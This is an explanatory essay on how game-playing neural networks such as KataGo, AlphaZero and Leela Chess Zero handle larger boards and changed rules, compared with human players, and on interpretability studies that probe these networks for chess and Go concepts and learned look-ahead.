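Board size is a convenient test of how far the network's skill extends, because the rules of Go stay the same while the board gradually becomes less like those used in training. In the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, KataGo's developer explained that a convolutional network can play on a larger board because it applies the same local calculation at every point, however many there are. The developer found that networks trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19 seemed to work reasonably well up to 29×29. According to KataGo's release notes for the larger boards, score estimates may be less accurate and the network may misjudge extremely large groups.

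A Go player called Friday9i later retrained KataGo on boards as large as 50×50, using three graphics cards for more than a year. In *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*, Friday9i describes how the standard network plays on each size and how much better the retrained one is, with Elo figures from games at 1,000 visits per move.

| Board | Standard network | Retrained network's advantage |
|---|---|---|
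| 19×19 | Trained on this size | About 25 Elo points |
| 25×25 | Strong | About 200 Elo points |
| 29×29 | Occasional errors, such as passing too early | About 600 Elo points |
| 30×30 to 40×40 | Frequent errors | Dominates |
| Above 40×40 | Frequent major mistakes unless a person intervenes | Dominates |

An advantage of 200 Elo points means winning about 76% of games, so the standard network still plays well on a 25×25 board, though not as well as it could. KataGo's page of extra networks says that the official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards with sides in the 30s. Yet the standard network played surprisingly well on 7×50 boards. These have 350 intersections, slightly fewer than the usual 361, so total area may matter more than length.

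The network's knowledge extends beyond its training, but it becomes less reliable the further the game is from what it trained on. A person playing on a 33×33 board for the first time would also play worse than usual, and might lose track of distant fights. But they would recognise that the game wasn't over as easily as they would on a normal board.

Further training can also make a network worse at things it could do before. One KataGo network trained only on 9×9 positions for a few months and became one of the strongest at that size. KataGo's developers warn that it will no longer evaluate other board sizes accurately. A professional who spent a few months on small boards might be out of practice on a full-sized one, but wouldn't have to relearn how to play on it.

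### A chess network on boards it had never seen

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran the most detailed test without retraining, in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to choose a move from the current position, with no search. It plays about as well as the average user of the chess website Lichess, so it is not superhuman. It learned by imitation instead of self-play, from about 525 million positions, mostly from online games, each paired with Stockfish's preferred move.

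Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise in real games when a pawn promotes. The researchers then tested the network on these positions and on some stranger ones, without forcing it to choose a legal move.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
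|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Starting positions shuffled without restriction | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Positions with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

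Chess960 is a rule variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The king must start between the rooks, and the two bishops must start on squares of opposite colours. In the last row of the table, White has up to 15 knights and four rooks.

The high rate of legal moves is good evidence that the network learned how the pieces move, not just which moves go with familiar positions. It also seems to have learned about pins, in which a piece can't move because it would expose its own king. Its only illegal moves in the unusual puzzles were with pinned pieces, and it made them in only 4 of the 342 positions that contained one.

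It is harder to tell how well the network chose among legal moves. A puzzle normally has one good move, while an opening position has several, so the percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable. In the shuffled starting positions, neither Stockfish nor the network ever moved a pawn by only one square, which leaves at most 12 moves. A player who chose from 12 moves at random would match Stockfish's first choice about 8% of the time and one of its top ten about 83% of the time. In Chess960, the network scored 22.7% and 88.8%. The second figure is only slightly better than random choice, but the first is far enough above it to suggest that the network had kept some useful opening knowledge.

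The 2% score in the positions with many knights may understate the network's ability, because White can have around a hundred legal moves there and many of them presumably win. But the network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves only 13.8% of the time, so it probably could barely tell good moves from bad ones.

### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play complete games of Chess960 and of the rule variant Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still has to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing every white piece.

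For each game, they held a tournament between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Stockfish can't play Horde, so they used a related engine, Fairy-Stockfish, for that game. Each pair played 100 games. The network also played people and other programs on Lichess.

| Game | Place out of six | Rating relative to the tournament average | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players it outranks | Legal moves |
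|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard chess | 3rd | +88 | 1550 | 48.5% | 99.92% |
| Chess960 | 5th | −110 | 1571 | 42.9% | 99.36% |
| Horde | 6th | −350 | 1178 | 8.4% | 95.96% |

The network was rated 115 points above level 2 Stockfish in standard chess and 124 points below it in Chess960. By Elo's formula, its expected score against that opponent fell from 66% to 33%. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, so this drop suggests that the network relied heavily on familiar positions. In the tournament games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, so the network did not even have to start from the shuffled positions.

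Against opponents on Lichess, the network seemed to do almost as well in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also depend on memorised openings, and shuffling the pieces takes these away from both sides, which is probably right. The network outranked a slightly smaller share of players in Chess960, but the researchers couldn't control who played against it, so a small difference means little. On this evidence, a new starting position hurts ordinary players about as much as it hurts the network. This counts against the view that people carry their knowledge over far better than a network does.

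The network had much more trouble with Horde. Only 96% of its moves were legal. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in only about one game in five. It finished last in the tournament and near the bottom on Lichess.

The network won 31 of its 250 tournament games as White. Mészáros and colleagues report 76 wins as Black, but their results table implies 45, with 76 as the total for both colours. They suggest that the network did better as Black because it adapted to the new goal of capturing everything. However, Black also won 61% of the games between versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an advantage large enough to explain the network's better results as Black. Capturing pieces is also usually a good idea in ordinary chess, so a network that had not adapted to the new goal would have taken the pawns too.

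### Transfer between games

A network can fail at a new game just because its outputs don't match the new game's moves. AlphaZero's policy network has an output for every possible move on a particular board, and the layers leading to those outputs are tied to that board. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers and colleagues removed this obstacle by using only convolutional layers and calculations that pool information from the whole board. They trained these networks by self-play on games from Ludii, a large library of board games, then tested them on other games and rule variants, both without further training (zero-shot) and with it.

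Similar networks for the board game Hex have played well on larger and smaller boards with no further training, and they improved after some practice on the larger boards. A network's failure on a new board is therefore weak evidence about what it has learned, unless its design allows it to play well there.

Video games allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have tested people on the same changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed 15 Atari games in ways meant to make them easier. They then tested people, as well as programs that had learned the original games by trial and error.

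People did better on 13 of the 15 altered games, and much better on 11. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where they may have learned a safe route that no longer worked when the maze changed. The programs' scores generally dropped. Programs given a description of the objects on the screen handled the changes better than one given only the pixels, but their scores also fell noticeably.

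The researchers picked these 15 games because most of the programs did worse on them and people could be expected to do at least as well as before. The count therefore overstates how often people and programs differ. But a drop in score on an easier game still needs explaining. If a program had learned how the game works, removing a difficulty should have helped it, or at least done no harm. These programs had no tree search to try out moves under the changed rules.

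### How people adapt

Sundong Kim's *The Othello AI Arena* (2025) describes in detail how a person works out changed rules. In Othello, players capture a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, and the player with more discs at the end wins. The Arena changes the board or the rules and gives a program about 60 seconds to prepare. Nobody tells the program what has changed, so it has to find out by trying moves. Kim's sample program plays about 3,000 simulated games in that time.

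Kim also observed a graduate student with a chess rating above 1800 and little experience of Othello. In one altered version, captures could pass over blocked squares. Within two games, the student noticed that the rules had changed and that play was now closer to ordinary Othello. Another version gave extra turns to the player with fewer discs. The student noticed the extra turns but thought they were a reward for moving quickly, and so hurried unnecessarily.

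The student then tried YINSH, a more complicated game, without knowing its rules. The student used the first game mainly to experiment, and when unsure of the rules, played cautious moves that would make sense in many games. That game took about 15 minutes, by the end of which the student had worked out roughly 70% of the basic mechanics. The student reached an intermediate level within two or three games.

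The student was one person from Kim's own research group, with plenty of experience of similar games, so the account shows what is possible but not what is typical. The comparison also reverses if we count time instead of games, because the program played its 3,000 games in a minute, while the student's three took about 45 minutes.

People can start even sooner if someone tells them the new rule. Grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played a match without castling in December 2019, and a tournament in Chennai used the same rule the following month. Tomašev and colleagues report that 89% of the tournament's games had a winner, whereas AlphaZero drew 97% of its slower games without castling. The players probably made many mistakes, but people make mistakes in ordinary chess too, and there is no figure for how often the same players drew under the usual rules.

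Some rule changes confuse even the best players. In *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants*, Doggers quotes Kramnik, who still found the principles of the sideways-pawn game "somewhat mysterious" after he studied how AlphaZero played it. Many of AlphaZero's moves would have been mistakes in ordinary chess. Kramnik had habits that depended on the old rules, as did the bridge experts who struggled when the order of play changed.

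Kramnik could still say which chess knowledge no longer applied. A pawn that can step sideways can leave a bad square, so players can't give each other permanent pawn weaknesses, which are central to chess strategy. Someone who sees this can stop relying on that one idea and keep the rest of what they know. Developers can't easily make such a correction to a trained network, so AlphaZero had to learn the whole game again.

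### Telling a language model the new rule

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can receive a new rule as a sentence, just as people can. This should make them good subjects for testing changed rules, but there are few recent tests of this kind.

*Game Arena* (2026) describes a competition in which each pair of language models plays 40 games of chess. A model receives the current position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. It loses if its move is still illegal after several chances to correct it. All the games follow the standard rules, but the same method would work for a rule variant. The organisers would only have to state the new rule in the instructions and change the code that checks each move.

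Such a test would have to measure legality separately from strength, as *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) does for ordinary chess puzzles. Its measure of legality is

$$1-\frac{\text{invalid answers}}{\text{positions tested}}$$

Skill may not carry over even when the rules stay the same. In the same study, one small model learned only from positions in Stockfish's games against itself, each paired with the best move, and it solved just 2.2% of the puzzles. The transformer of Mészáros and colleagues also learned from positions paired with Stockfish's moves, yet it found the first move in 70.5% of its ordinary puzzles. The puzzles and the models were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. One possible reason for the gap is that online games contain many blunders to punish, while Stockfish's games against itself contain few.

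*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (May 2025) changes how chess pieces move. It defines eight types of piece and gives each one a rule, some familiar, such as moving any distance diagonally, and some new, such as moving exactly two squares forward. A language model has to infer the rules, and a second model judges whether its answers mean the same as the true ones. Explicit reasoning could make models worse at this task, though models released since then may do much better.

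Inferring a hidden rule is a different task from applying a stated one, so it doesn't test the main advantage that a language model should have over KataGo. A better test would state the rule, check that the model's moves obey it, and then use positions in which the rule changes the best move. For instance, in the sideways-pawn game, two pawns are worth slightly more than a knight. A model that moved its pawns legally but never traded a knight for two pawns would have learned what the rule permits without working out its consequences. Many human players would probably avoid the trade at first too, so the test would also need to measure how quickly the model and the human players each start making it.

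## What the networks represent

We can't tell from a strong move how the engine chose it, so some researchers look inside the network. Their work is the best evidence that engines share something with human players. Networks trained without any human games contain many of the ideas in chess books, and at least one can work out a few moves ahead without a search.

### How to read a concept from a network

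A network turns a position into lists of numbers called activations, one list for each layer. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. The activations are unlabeled, so researchers have to test whether they represent a concept such as king safety.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a concept from the activations. A linear probe estimates the concept's value as

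$$\hat c=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}+b$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the activations of one layer, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. Researchers fit the probe on positions for which they already know the right value $c$, then test it on others. A common score is

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average value. Suppose the king-safety values of four positions are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 2. A probe that always answered 3, the average, would have a total of 20, so $r^2$ is 0.9.

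The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute king safety from the positions of the pieces. Researchers also run the same probe on the raw board or on an untrained network, to check that the probe's success depends on the network's training.

The main weakness of probing is that a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. You can often guess from a shopping list whether a family has a baby, though nobody wrote the list to record that. Similarly, a network's activations may encode a concept only as a by-product. To show that the network uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

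### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, carried out the largest search for human concepts in a self-play engine. They took positions from 100,000 human games. Their concepts included the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer, at many points in AlphaZero's million-step training run.

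Many of the probes worked well. From about the tenth layer of a well-trained network, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Others detected whether a player could capture the enemy queen, or whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The checkmate probe became more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network gradually computes what the opponent could do next.

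McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts. The table combines these results with those from the probes and AlphaZero's choice of openings.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material (the pieces each side has) begins to predict AlphaZero's evaluations |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts become easier to read, and king safety, threats and mobility begin to predict evaluations too |
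| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopts the standard openings |
| After 128,000 | The values of the pieces settle close to those that beginners learn |

Kramnik was a co-author of this study too. Before he saw the measurements, he looked at samples of 100 games between networks from different stages of training. He thought the network at 16,000 steps had only a crude idea of material, while the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp of it. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His account fits the measurements well, which suggests that the probes track something that affects how AlphaZero plays.

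Like human beginners, AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first, but its openings didn't develop as they did in the history of chess. In the oldest recorded games, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more openings over the centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down.

Engines trained in the same way can also favor different moves. At one point in the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, the engines from two of four training runs put about 90% of their probability on a knight move, and the other two put nearly as much on a pawn move. The two moves are about equally good according to human theory. So when an engine and a person favor different moves, that is weak evidence that they understand the game differently.

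### Concepts that are missing or fade

Some concepts were hard to read at any layer, and many of these involved pawns. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect this is partly due to their method. They limited each probe to a small share of the activations, which makes it harder to read anything spread across many squares, and there are usually more pawns than any other kind of piece.

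Other concepts, including threats and the balance of material, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Their probes identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

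The drop in the later layers may also have a more ordinary explanation. The last layers have to produce a move and an evaluation, so they may no longer need the steps that led there, just as someone adding up a column of figures doesn't keep the carried digits. The drop shows that a simple probe can't find the human concept in those layers, but not that another concept has replaced it.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a much higher score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation terms don't need to account for this, because its search plays out the captures before evaluating a position. AlphaZero's network can't rely on that, so it has to account for the capture itself. The probe's apparent errors reflected a difference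 in how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation.

Probes have found human concepts in Go networks as well. For *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 10,000 games with written comments by people. They could partly predict from a network's activations whether a commentator would mention terms such as ko or atari. This worked for both a network trained by imitation and one trained by reinforcement, the trial-and-error method behind self-play.

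All of this evidence is about which concepts a researcher can read from a network's activations. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests a language model on Go terms, warns that finding a concept in a model's activations doesn't mean the model can apply it when choosing a move.

### Looking ahead without a search

The strongest evidence that a network uses what it represents comes from Leela Chess Zero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network with the search switched off. Even then, the network has a rating above 2,600 on Lichess.

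In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network receives only the starting position. If it finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should already contain information about the rook's later move to h4.

This transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which allowed Jenner and colleagues to intervene on one square at a time. Their method, activation patching, works like this:

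1. They give the network a puzzle and record the probability $p$ of the correct move.
2. They change one detail of the board, such as adding or removing a piece. They pick a change that strongly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects a weaker network's, so that it is likely to matter only to a player who looks ahead.
3. They run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
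4. They measure how far this lowers the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

In the tenth layer, the square where the player's next piece would land (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the square of the first move and the altered square, replacing the activations of the most influential square in each puzzle lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

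Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the decision. In a transformer, attention heads control how much information each square takes from every other square. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. They set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to cut a 50% probability to 18%. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections had a much smaller effect.

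A probe could also read the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network. Probing alone wouldn't show whether Leela used this information, and patching alone wouldn't show what the information was, but together they make a good case that the network represents a future move and relies on it.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. The results show that Leela can look ahead in difficult positions, but not how often it does. The researchers also tested only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives.

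Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network considers more than one line of play. In 609 puzzles, Cruz interfered with the network's representation of the squares in one promising line, and the network often switched to another. Cruz also found traces of later moves, up to the player's fourth, though a probe could detect the fourth only poorly. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved.

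This look-ahead depends on the rules of ordinary chess. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. When they blocked information about a future move from passing through the matching heads, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. The network's input also encodes which squares the pieces can reach from each other. If knights moved differently, the knight links would connect the wrong squares, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the network could correct them without retraining.

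### When the network finds the move and plays another

Later work shows that looking ahead correctly doesn't guarantee that the network plays the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed Leela's activations after each layer straight into the part of the network that picks a move, to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the network had the right move at a middle layer but ended up choosing a wrong one.

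Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. Look-ahead seemed to be working, since the future moves were readable and still affected the output. But the network usually replaced a check or capture with a quiet move. In 87% of the puzzles, the right move began a line that sacrificed material.

To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers shifted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change corrected 519 wrong answers and introduced 129 new errors.

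The network's caution usually improves its play. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, adding the last layer raised the rating from 1,670 to 2,268, so the processing that makes the network fail these puzzles also makes it much stronger overall. Search corrects the mistake if it runs for long enough.

Close to a quarter of the forgotten puzzles were checkmates in two moves. A cautious person might turn down a risky sacrifice, but someone who had seen a forced checkmate would hardly reject it as unsafe. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. Different parts of the network can therefore produce conflicting results, and without search nothing reconciles them.

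A tester who looked only at Leela's moves would conclude that it had missed the checkmate, even though a probe would suggest that it had found it. Whether the network "understood" the position then depends on whether understanding has to guide action. Under the criteria discussed earlier, it does, because a player can't plan with a model it can't act on.

### How Leela Zero reads ladders

For Go, the most detailed study of this kind, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023), examines how Leela Zero's network evaluates ladders, in which one player chases the other's group. A ladder breaker is a stone that lets the chased group escape. Unlike KataGo's network, Leela Zero's has to evaluate ladders from the board alone.

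Du made 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a ladder breaker. Leela Zero typically gave the attacker's next ladder move a probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. Du then copied activations from the network's run on the board with the breaker into its run on the board without it, and measured how much of the difference this reproduced.

Copying only channel 118, one of the network's 256 channels, in the first five of its 40 layers reproduced 79.9% of the difference, which would cut the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel reproduced only 15.7%. Information can travel only two points per layer, so the signal appears about as early as it could.

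Channel 118 seems to mark whether a stone lies in a certain direction, regardless of whether anyone is being chased that way. The rest of the network has to combine this with other information. Du showed that the channel is not the network's concept of a ladder by moving a stone so that there was no ladder. The network's choice of move changed completely, but the channel hardly changed.

The network also uses different channels for ladders that run in different directions, and it had to learn each case from its own games. A person who has learned how ladders work can follow one towards any corner, because the reason it works doesn't depend on the direction. Leela Zero was also worse at judging ladders that started out longer or shorter than usual, so Du tested only two starting lengths. Du suggests that long ladders are hard for the network because strong players almost never play them out.

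Even so, the channel does much the same job as a beginner's finger on the board, and it affects the network's moves. Ju and colleagues report a similar resemblance in a network with some transformer layers. In one position, the network's attention fell only on the white stones that survived to the end of the game. In another, it linked three stones in a ladder with the friendly stone they could reach. These examples come from two selected games, and attention shows where a network takes information from but not how the network uses it.

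### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero may also have ideas that people lack. An ordinary probe can't find them, because it needs examples of a concept that someone has already identified. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues instead compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two. They used mathematical optimisation to find directions that depended on as few activations as possible.

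The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares searching for concepts in a network to finding a needle in a haystack, because a network could represent so many things. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it passed two tests. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to be able to learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, and the concept had to fit the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from games between strong human players.

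Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied the lines AlphaZero preferred, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though some improved more than others.

If the grandmasters learned general ideas, then some of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to people but they can learn it. The final positions were different from the ones the grandmasters had studied, so this would be a better result than memorising an engine's moves. It would also be evidence against the view that an engine's intuition will always be alien to people.

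The evidence is thin, however, because there were only four players and some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The right answer was also whatever AlphaZero played, so a grandmaster could score better by learning which moves it tends to play, including some that make little sense against people, such as forcing a draw when a trickier move would also have been safe. "Novel" here meant rare in the recorded games of strong players, and some of those players may already know such ideas.

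### Is it the same concept?

McGrath and colleagues trained and tested their probes on positions from human games. If two versions of "the king is safe" differed in one position in a thousand, they would differ in about 30 of the 30,000 test positions. A probe would score almost equally well whichever version the network had learned. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a concept from something that merely accompanies it.

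A faulty way of counting liberties could pass such a test and still fail on rings. In a comment on Du's post, KataGo's developer pointed to other positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari. He took this as a sign that networks accumulate rules of thumb that almost always work, instead of learning one correct method.

He also said, in the networks' favour, that strong players usually care about how many moves the opponent would really need to capture a group, not its literal number of liberties. A group might have two liberties, but if the opponent has to play a preparatory move before filling one of them, capturing it takes three moves. A network that tracked the number of moves needed would be close to an expert's concept even if its count differed from the rulebook's. Unlike such a network, an expert can also count the literal liberties when they matter.

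A simpler test is to vary komi. Leela Zero's inputs indicate whether the player to move receives 7.5 points or gives them away. It trained only on those two cases, but people can set the inputs to values in between. KataGo's developer recalled that some of the smaller networks then gave fairly sensible answers, while some later and larger ones gave nonsense. Ordinary games would not reveal this difference, because all of these networks would appear to understand komi.

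Interventions can help distinguish a concept from a substitute, but they have limits. If a queen is shielding its king, a researcher can't change whether the opponent can capture the queen without changing other facts about the position. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

The human concepts are also measured inexactly. McGrath and colleagues measured king safety with Stockfish's formula, which no grandmaster would accept as a definition. A perfect score would show only that AlphaZero's representation matched that formula, not that it matched a human player's idea of king safety.

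Self-play engines seem to rediscover many human concepts in a form that works for ordinary positions. The order in which the concepts appear, Kramnik's independent account and the experiments on Leela all make it unlikely that the match is a coincidence. But the fact that engines and people agree on ordinary positions gives little reason to expect them to agree on strange ones, and the ladder study shows that a familiar judgement can be built from very different parts.

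### Conventions and the reasons for rules

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that gives each position a number. This definition covers king safety, atari and the score, but not conventions. For example, whether two players can leave dead stones on the board depends on what they have agreed as well as on where the stones are.

Du's study found that Leela Zero stores information about passing along the top edge of the board. From this, Du predicted that rotating a particular position would change the network's probability of passing, and in one orientation the probability was two to three times as high as in the others. No rule or custom of Go distinguishes the top of the board from the bottom. The network estimates how good a pass is, and the location where this estimate is stored slightly distorts it. Nothing in the study suggests that the network represents an agreement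 to stop playing.

A researcher could probably train a probe to recognise positions in which people would stop playing, because the territory in them looks settled. Success would show that the network represents whether territory is settled. To show that it also represents the custom of stopping, the researcher would need equally settled positions that people treat differently because of what the players have said to each other. A self-play network receives no input about what players say.

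Probes are even less able to detect whether a network represents the reason for a rule. A rule that applies in every position has the same value everywhere, so a probe has no variation to predict, and the denominator of $r^2$ is zero. KataGo trained under several ko rules, so researchers could look for how its network represents the differences between them. That would show how the choice of rule changes good play, but not whether the network contains anything like the reason for having a ko rule at all. A network that outputs only moves and evaluations can't answer a question about the reason, as a person could, so the lack of an answer isn't evidence either way.
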